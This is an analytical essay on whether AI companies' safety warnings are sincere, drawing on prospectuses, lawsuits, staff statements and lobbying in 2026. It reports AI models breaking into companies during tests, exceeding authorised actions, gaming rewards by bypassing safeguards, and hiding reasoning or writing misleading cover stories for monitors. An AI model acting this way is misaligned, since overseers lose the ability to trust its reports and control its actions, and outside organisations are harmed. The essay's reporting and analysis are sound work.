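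The same caution applies to Anthropic. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its November delay is better evidence because, by Amodei's account, nothing in particular forced it. Even so, the delay came at the end of a year in which every large developer had reason to worry about more bad publicity.

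The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than OpenAI's training pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. A company that sincerely believed its warnings would shelve such a model, but so would one that was careful about sales, since businesses do not want software that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had a new flagship soon afterwards. thezvi's *AI #196* notes that it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by Thanksgiving, so the shelving probably cost it a month or two of sales from one model.

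OpenAI has also delayed a model when no incident had prompted it to. In July 2025 Altman postponed the company's first open-weight model in years, for the second time that summer, because he wanted more safety tests. That was reasonable, since an open-weight model can't be recalled once it is released. But *TechCrunch* reported that on the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests. OpenAI wanted its own model to be the best of its kind, so it had a reason to keep working on it even if it was already safe. It released the model in August.

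### Google, Meta and xAI

Google delayed Gemini 3 Deep Think for safety evaluations before releasing it in December 2025, according to *AI Roundup 147*. In 2026 it does not appear to have announced any pauses like OpenAI's, although it had similar reason to. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google restricted access to the first of its Gemini 4 models at the end of September, then went ahead with its four autumn releases.

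Meta's record is slightly better than its reputation. On 5 August it disclosed that its Muse model had got onto the internet and broken into another company during a test, which it blamed on a misconfiguration. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse launch over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reports in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and he used this to argue that the industry did not need a common slowdown. Nobody outside Meta can check the original launch date either, so anyone who credits Amodei with a delay on his word should give Zuckerberg some credit too.

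xAI does not appear to have announced a comparable delay. Musk agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should slow down, but his company has given up less for that view than Meta, which rejects it.

### What the companies kept

Between Amodei's two essays, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," in a remark reprinted by Freedom Bunker. That describes both essays fairly. But Anthropic said in its prospectus that a continuous, overlapping series of releases was essential to staying at the frontier, and it has kept to that schedule so far.

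If Anthropic needs 26 weeks for each generation of models, and the whole six-week delay falls on one generation, that generation takes 32 weeks. If the company is also improving its models at twice its earlier rate, as METR estimates, the delay reduces that to about 1.6 times. Even after its most publicised sacrifice, Anthropic would be developing AI considerably faster than it did in 2025.

Anthropic also gave up a promise to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It made the promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards it must have in place to the abilities of its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a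 competitor. Anthropic's reason was the race argument, that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace.

The argument is coherent, but Anthropic already knew it when it made the pledge in 2023. A pause was a distant possibility then, but by 2026 Anthropic had models that might trigger one, which made the pledge harder to keep. Under the new version, a company with a clear lead should delay until it has a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up the lead. If leads are as short as Amodei thinks, the policy now calls for Anthropic to delay by a few months at most, however dangerous the model.

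Amodei says Anthropic was already holding Mythos back in the month it dropped the pledge. The two decisions are consistent if the company is willing to delay a model but wants to decide each time whether to do so and for how long. An executive who trusts his judgement and fears being left behind would want that freedom, and so would one who expects safety to become inconvenient. The old pledge would have helped outsiders tell these two kinds of executive apart, because they could have compared Anthropic's actions with its promise.

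## What they tell investors and courts, and what their staff do

In September 2026, while Anthropic's lawyers were still working on its S-1, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a joke risk factor for the filing, which began by warning that there was "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". About six weeks later, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

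### Why a prospectus is better evidence than an essay

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company if its S-1 contains a false statement that matters to investors or leaves out a fact they needed. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Executives who sign the document can be liable too, unless they show they checked it with reasonable care. If Amodei exaggerates in an essay, he mainly risks his reputation, so the S-1 deserves more trust where the two cover the same facts.

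The law, though, gives shareholders who lose money grounds to complain about a danger the company hid, but hardly any to complain about one it exaggerated, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, makes this point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and notes that sprawling lists are common.

Anthropic's list of risks fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28 per cent. The list in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, fills 38 of just over 250 pages, or about 15 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's 93 pages also cover data centre protests, copyright suits and the loss of key staff, so the difference does not show that Anthropic worries more than Musk does.

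People rarely expect the public to read their private messages, so they have less reason to tailor them to it. They may still be flattering a donor or trying to win an argument with a colleague.

### Anthropic's S-1 and Amodei's essays

The table compares what Anthropic and Amodei have told the public with what the company told investors. Two entries rely on thezvi's close reading of the S-1.

| Subject | To the public | To investors |
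|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance at 10 to 25 per cent | AI could pose "existential risks to humanity" |
| Recursive self-improvement | A danger that needs a legal speed limit | The core of the business plan, in thezvi's reading |
| Slowing down alone | Anthropic may hold back even at a cost | Most pacing must cover the whole industry, in thezvi's reading |
| Safety measures | They have cost revenue and part of Anthropic's lead | They make Anthropic better placed than a typical company |

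Anthropic could hardly have left human extinction out of its prospectus, because lawyers could have used Amodei's essays to argue that it had omitted a known risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports his estimate of the odds. The company also acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern. Because the essays more or less forced this disclosure, it adds little to the evidence that Amodei believes what he wrote.

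The admission also does little to deter investors. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so an investor can't protect himself by choosing one over the other. A company's promise to slow down while its rivals do not would reduce profits in a future where the shareholders survive. We should therefore expect a company that is selling shares to be fairly open about extinction and guarded about slowing down, whatever it believes.

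thezvi thinks Anthropic was not even very open about extinction. He complains that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. In his view the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

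The dull tone may owe more to the lawyers. A risk factor has to explain how something could hurt shareholders, so after Anthropic says its models may outrun its safety measures, it adds that this "could adversely affect our business". Any company would have to write about a catastrophe this way. The tone is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is less worried than Amodei claims. The length of the list is also poor evidence that it is more worried than other companies.

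Anthropic's factual statements about its own work are more useful. Nolan quotes the company telling investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accident.

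These passages would not reassure customers who want a dependable product. They also describe things happening inside the company, which are riskier to invent than a guess about the future. They agree with Amodei's essays, so Anthropic has told investors much the same thing as the public about whether the danger is real and growing.

### What Anthropic told investors about its own speed

The agreement is weaker on recursive self-improvement. Amodei asks Congress for a speed limit on it, while thezvi reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on it. Under the race argument, Amodei could sincerely hold both positions. But an investor who read only the S-1 would see the technique mainly as something Anthropic needs to succeed at.

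Anthropic told investors that flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. In an amended S-1, the company said it may soon cross its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", although it has not found that any current model does so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed at once when development sped up, and might miss it again.

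The same amendment contains the strongest evidence that Anthropic believes its own warnings. The company told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If thezvi is right about the business plan, Anthropic was warning investors that it could not yet safely complete that plan. A company that only wanted to excite investors would have kept the timing vague and omitted the obstacle. But Anthropic may also have wanted protection from lawsuits if the plan fails, so the passage is good evidence but not conclusive.

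Thezvi concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but considers the rest of its pacing programme useless unless the whole industry joins. This is a little harsh, because the S-1 also disclosed the six-week training delay. The position is still more modest than the one Anthropic gave reporters a month later, when a spokesperson told Axios, "We may slow down or hold back even when it costs us."

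The difference matters because a shareholder could sue over it. If Anthropic expected to stop for a year on its own, that would be among the most important facts about its future profits, and hiding it from investors would be legally risky. Its leaders most likely expect to make small sacrifices alone, but large ones only if other companies do the same. Both the race argument and the rivalry view predict this.

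Anthropic also cannot easily blame its shareholders if it does not slow down. According to thezvi, its founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. If the founders chose to accept a costly delay, the public shareholders could not outvote them.

The prospectus also presents safety as a strength, but says much less than Amodei's essay about what the company gives up for it. Anthropic describes itself as taking a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and in the founders' letter it calls itself "deeply values-driven". The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling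 point. Under the sales view, we would expect a company to write this to investors. But a founder who really thought caution was good business would write it too, and Amodei's Race to the Top depends on that belief.

Anthropic did lose customers over one dispute described in the S-1. It refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

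Anthropic could have kept the government's business by giving way, so its refusal is evidence that its leaders mean some of what they say about the misuse of AI. It is much weaker evidence that they mean what they say about the speed of AI development, because a company can refuse to build weapons and still develop everything else as fast as possible.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

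Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. He already owned a competitor, xAI, so he had an obvious interest in winning. The lawsuit made public what the founders had written to each other between 2015 and 2018, when most had no reason to expect anyone else to read it.

Some of the messages suggest that OpenAI's founders believed their warnings. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for the new laboratory and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, and Sutskever responded to its argument in an email. He accepted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system, and thought OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. For the time being he wanted to keep sharing it "for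 recruitment purposes".

The best evidence of belief is from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, objected that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute power over AGI. They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and said that they shared this fear but that the structure would let Musk become the dictator instead. Musk, their most important donor, replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. They would have had little reason to risk his funding if they had treated the danger as a publicity theme.

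Other messages are about beating Google, beginning in May 2015, when Altman said someone other than Google should build AI first. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to pay more for talent or "get whipped by Deepmind", and said DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. Early in 2018 he argued that OpenAI's only hope of competing with Google was to attach itself to his car company, Tesla. That December, after leaving OpenAI's board, he said it had zero chance of mattering beside DeepMind without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

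Brockman's private notes from 2017 show that he was also thinking about money. As he considered a for-profit company without Musk, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote this around the time he and Sutskever warned Musk about dictatorship. He could have had both concerns, and the note doesn't show which one, if either, drove his decisions.

The rivalry view holds that companies warn of danger in order to slow others down. In the messages about Google, the founders instead planned to hire better people, raise more money and build faster, so the messages are not evidence for that view. Musk wanted to beat Google in particular because he thought a victory for DeepMind would be terrible, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the Oxford model's terms, his enmity was very high, and the model predicts that a team with such high enmity will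 cut corners to win.

The messages therefore support the race argument. Fear made the founders go faster, and each came to suspect the others of wanting too much power. Both sides in the lawsuit chose which messages to publicise, so the collection may exaggerate the quarrels. It also ends years before ChatGPT, so it can't show why Altman wanted limits in 2026.

Musk lost in May 2026. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

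### A letter the executives signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

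The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which explains its timing well enough, but the signatories' concern was broader. They particularly feared recursive self-improvement by misaligned systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many of them just felt a general unease with several causes.

The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, although newspapers presented the letter as staff speaking out. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Employees risk very little by signing a letter that their chief executive has signed or their employer helped to write, and they may even please their managers. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they believe, and the letter cannot independently confirm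 what the executives say.

A few signatories risked more. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed, and less than two months later his chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions do not quite conflict, because one can want the tools for a slowdown and oppose using them, but a Meta employee could not assume that signing would help his career. Others went well beyond the agreed text. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

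### What staff said in November

Four months later, some employees were saying more than their executives wanted to say. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some employees think researchers will find a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

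Mills' sources said that more capable models are better at earning their rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, which can include bypassing their safeguards. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. But the sources said the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

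The sources' account closely matches what Anthropic had told investors a month earlier about models that conceal their objectives. The sources had reasons to talk to a reporter and the company had reasons to avoid a lawsuit, so shared self-interest probably doesn't explain the match. This agreement is one of the better reasons to think that the alarm has a basis in test results, at least at Anthropic.

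Several employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and said those executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These insiders complained that the danger is worse than their bosses admit. If the warnings were mainly salesmanship, we would instead expect disillusioned insiders to leak that the models are weaker than advertised and that the talk of danger is publicity.

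The two dozen employees may not be typical, since people who worry about safety are more likely than contented colleagues to talk to a reporter. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, so they would be less than 0.5 per cent of its staff even if they all worked there. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* points out that the employees are unnamed and that the article includes no response from executives to the charge about profits. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismisses the story as "AI FUD" (spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt) but offers no evidence that the sources were wrong.

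Some of the remedies discussed inside the companies would also be good for business. One is to keep the most capable models in-house and let outsiders use them only through finished products, much as Ben Thompson had predicted in June. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that if the models prove unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", but he regards the fears as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He sells chips to those labs and presumably does not expect them to close. Still, his remark shows what is odd about an employee who thinks his company's models cannot be controlled and keeps helping to build them. The employee can cite the race argument or the hope of fixing the problem from inside, and his salary may also be a reason to stay.

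Staff opinion is much better evidence about the danger than about executives' motives. Employees run the tests, so an executive who had invented the problem would have to deceive the people best able to detect the deception. But an executive who doubted the danger could still hire people who feared it, let them speak freely, and profit from the impression they made.

### People who left

Resigning costs an employee more than signing a letter, especially at a company about to sell its shares. AI companies pay employees partly in shares that become theirs gradually, usually over about four years, and someone who leaves early loses the rest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, ten weeks before its shares began trading, and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, but nobody has published what it would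 have been worth.

His resignation fits the test for a costly signal, because someone who thought the danger was hype would have had good reason to stay and collect the shares. He probably lost less than it seems, since a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic can easily find another well-paid job, but by waiting he could have had both the new job and the shares.

Coxon also says that the people he left behind sincerely fear AI. He thinks they are behaving recklessly, so he has little reason to flatter them. Semafor reports that one of his colleagues then publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent. If Coxon is right, the developers believe their own warnings and carry on anyway, which he considers worse than lying.

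In an earlier case, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, where he worked on forecasting and governance, in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose even shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose his shares, which he told the New York Times were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the condition and he kept the shares.

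The employees who left have shown what they believe more convincingly than any executive. But they are a small and unusual group, and the thousands who stayed have not shown that they disagree. The departures are also weak evidence of whether the executives are sincere. Kokotajlo left because he thought OpenAI's leaders did not take the danger seriously enough, while Coxon says the leaders of the company he left do.

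### Promises to give the money away

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the promise, they have much less to gain personally from frightening investors into buying. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and alarming essays raise the price by a tenth. He would gain $1 billion and keep $200 million of it.

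He still has a motive to raise the price, because two hundred million dollars is a lot of money and a founder who believes in his charities wants to give them more. If he gives to organisations that study AI risk or campaign for regulation, he also gains influence over a debate he is part of. A pledge also does nothing to weaken the wish to beat a rival.

It is doubtful that the founders are bound by their promise, because a general promise to give away a fortune one day is hard to enforce. They have also had little chance to keep it, since their shares had no public market until 19 November. By contrast, a donor who has already given shares to a charitable fund cannot take them back. Many of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity, and the company has given those pledges some legal weight. Thezvi explains that it issues special shares almost entirely in proportion to what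 each employee has pledged, and that these shares carry votes on certain questions but no right to profits. Pledging therefore gives employees a little power inside the company.

Outsiders will learn more from how quickly Anthropic's founders donate than from the percentage they announced. Technology billionaires often make large pledges, whatever their views on AI. Musk and Altman have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, which its organisers describe as a moral commitment, not a legal contract. Zuckerberg opposes a common slowdown, yet in 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99 per cent of their Facebook shares, a larger proportion than Anthropic's founders have offered.

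## Which laws they ask for and which they oppose

In May 2023, Altman urged a Senate committee to require licenses for powerful AI. A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules. Through freedom of information requests, he had obtained the company's papers on the EU's AI Act from the European Commission. In one, from September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that used a model in those ways, which would mostly have been their customers.

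The version of the Act the European Parliament approved that June no longer treated general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI and other companies had asked for this change.

This doesn't fit the rivalry view well. Heavy paperwork for every general-purpose model would have hurt a small European developer more than OpenAI, so a company trying to raise its rivals' costs should have let the rule pass. Altman could also say he wanted licences for future models far stronger than GPT-3. Still, his company asked for lenient rules in the actual text even though he had asked for strict rules in general.

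### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have applied only to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate such risks. Meta had the most to lose, because it might have had to answer for copies of its open models that it no longer controlled. Anthropic first asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to limit lawsuits before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", which is weak support from a company founded on safety. Musk backed the bill even though it would have bound xAI.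 He was suing OpenAI at the time, but the law would have burdened xAI about as much as OpenAI, so his support is better evidence of belief than his three words in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have reduced OpenAI's paperwork without repealing any law.

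Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it already published most of what the law requires. Competitors that published less had slightly more to do. But the difference is a few documents and some staff, so supporting the law would be a poor way to slow Google down. thezvi adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use.

Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass two more transparency laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Two other California bills deal with who checks the developers. As first written, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and developers could have used the certification as a defence in court. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. A certificate that protects against lawsuits is worth most to the companies with the most customers, so a large developer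 acting from self-interest should much prefer SB 813 to AB 1405. In his November essay, Amodei rejects that kind of protection.

### Blocking the states

The companies disagree most over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains supporters' argument that differing state laws would make compliance expensive for companies that operate nationwide. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI bills.

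Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, cited two people who knew of the effort in reporting that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium. Amodei also opposed the moratorium publicly, so in this case the company's private lobbying matched his public position. White House officials resented the lobbying, and the government had the power to hurt Anthropic and later did. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

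The White House and its allies kept trying to override state AI laws. House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, and the state replaced the law before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The Colorado law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so Musk could oppose it and still fear a catastrophe without contradicting himself.

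The House bill with the best prospects has moved closer to the states' position. It began in June 2026 as a 269-page draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, fines of up to $1 million a day, and a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

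In July the two representatives introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, still wants a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December its president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in objecting to a three-year freeze on state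 laws.

Federal preemption of state AI laws saves every large developer money, so lobbying for it is little evidence of rivalry. It does cast some doubt on whether executives believe their own warnings, because an executive who thinks AI might escape human control within a year should hesitate to remove the only binding American rules before Congress has replaced them.

### Amodei's five principles

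The law Amodei outlined on 30 November would apply only to frontier companies, but he gives no revenue or compute figure to define them. The table lists his five principles, as summarized by Diario TI, and the main question each leaves open.

| Principle | What a frontier company would have to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents | Who decides whether an assessment is good enough |
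| Testing and audits | Let the government or licensed testers examine models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security | What counts as an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors have | What they may see and publish |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next | What "much more capable" means |
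| Pacing | Stop training or deployment at capability thresholds until its safeguards catch up | Where the thresholds lie |

Regulators could block a release, a training run or a model's internal use. That power goes well beyond SB 53, which only requires companies to disclose information. thezvi supports the first two principles but thinks they are too weak, because the leading companies already test their models and a company such as Meta or xAI could technically comply with a reporting rule without changing much.

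The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei, quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. During the wait, the company could sell the new model and use it for safety work, but could not use it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

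The rule becomes stricter as AI development speeds up. If a company produces a much better model every 180 days, a 90-day wait leaves its newest model available for capabilities research half the time. If it produces one every 90 days, its capabilities researchers always work with the previous generation.

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Five upgrades of 5 per cent each, on whatever scale the law adopts, compound to a 28 per cent improvement. Congress could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had to wait.

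The speed limit would most hurt companies where AI already does much of the research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them. Google is another, since *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance. The rule would therefore burden Anthropic at least as much as most comparable rivals, even though it would keep the companies in the same order.

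Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills on chips and China. The bills would cost Nvidia a lot and Anthropic almost nothing, and they might leave more chips for American buyers. They fit the rivalry view much better than his speed limit does.

### The draft that leaked

Six weeks before the essay, Owen Dahlkamp of Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

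Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt a model's development or use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Registered evaluators would examine the developers periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

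The next table compares the draft with what Amodei proposed before and after it. The June column comes from *Policy on the AI Exponential* and from *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026), which reported the company's statement to Congress.

| | June proposal | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground for stopping a model** | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | Unacceptable risk, or capabilities ahead of safeguards |
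| **Who decides** | The government, after outside tests | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators |
| **AI that speeds up AI research** | One of the four areas | Not among the three causes | Subject to a waiting period |
| **State laws** | Stay in force unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Give way on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | May be stricter than federal law in most areas |

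Critics said the private draft was weaker than Amodei's public position. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government would be powerless against a model that might kill only a few people. This is slightly overstated, because the duties to test and report would still apply to such a model, but officials could not use the bill to take it off the market.

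Anthropic replied that the draft contained the proposals the company had openly advocated since June. A spokesperson told AFP that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models" (*Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, AFP report carried by Yeni Şafak).

The answer is partly right, because in June Amodei already wanted to confine the blocking power to specific risks and to protect companies from political favouritism, and requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable way to do that. Yeni Şafak says the override of state law contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two are consistent if Anthropic considered its own draft a strong federal law, though few safety advocates would agree.

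The answer does not explain the high threshold. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53, where they define the dangers that a company must plan for and disclose. Using the same figures to decide when the government may stop a model, and also requiring the danger to be imminent, instead restricts the government. A model that would probably help someone build a weapon in two years is not an imminent danger, and by the time it is, a court order may come too late, especially for an open model.

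The draft omits automated AI research, which is even harder to reconcile with the essays. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing ability to build its successors as a main reason for alarm. A month later, his company's lobbyists were circulating a bill that would not let the government act on the basis of that ability alone.

Anthropic stood to benefit from limits on the government's power. The government's June order had kept Fable and Mythos switched off until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials might have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI and Google would have had the same protection, but Anthropic needed it most because it had quarrelled most with the Trump administration. Anthropic also had a principled reason, since a president who dislikes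 a company should not be able to switch off its products at will.

After Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked, some safety advocates said it made them "viscerally angry", and by 20 October the company had promised to rewrite part of it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei defended stricter state laws in November, but we cannot tell whether he would have done so without the leak.

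A more charitable explanation is that a modest bill may have been the most that could pass in October, when Republicans controlled Congress and Trump opposed strict rules. By the end of November the Democrats had won the House, and a sincere advocate would then ask for more. But the House bill that Bullock considered stronger already had a Republican sponsor in July, so political realism does not fully explain the draft either.

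### OpenAI's limits, Hassabis's body and the White House accord

Altman and Brockman ask frontier developers to agree on limits and give the government no specific role. They propose basing thresholds on perplexity but suggest no figures, and they do not say what would happen to a company that passed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale of capability.

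Perplexity would need careful rules to serve that purpose. Companies divide text into different units, so their models' perplexities per unit are not directly comparable. They would have to use a common unit, such as the character, and test on text that no model had seen in training. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model while barely changing its perplexity, so a company could stay short of a threshold while its models became more dangerous. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

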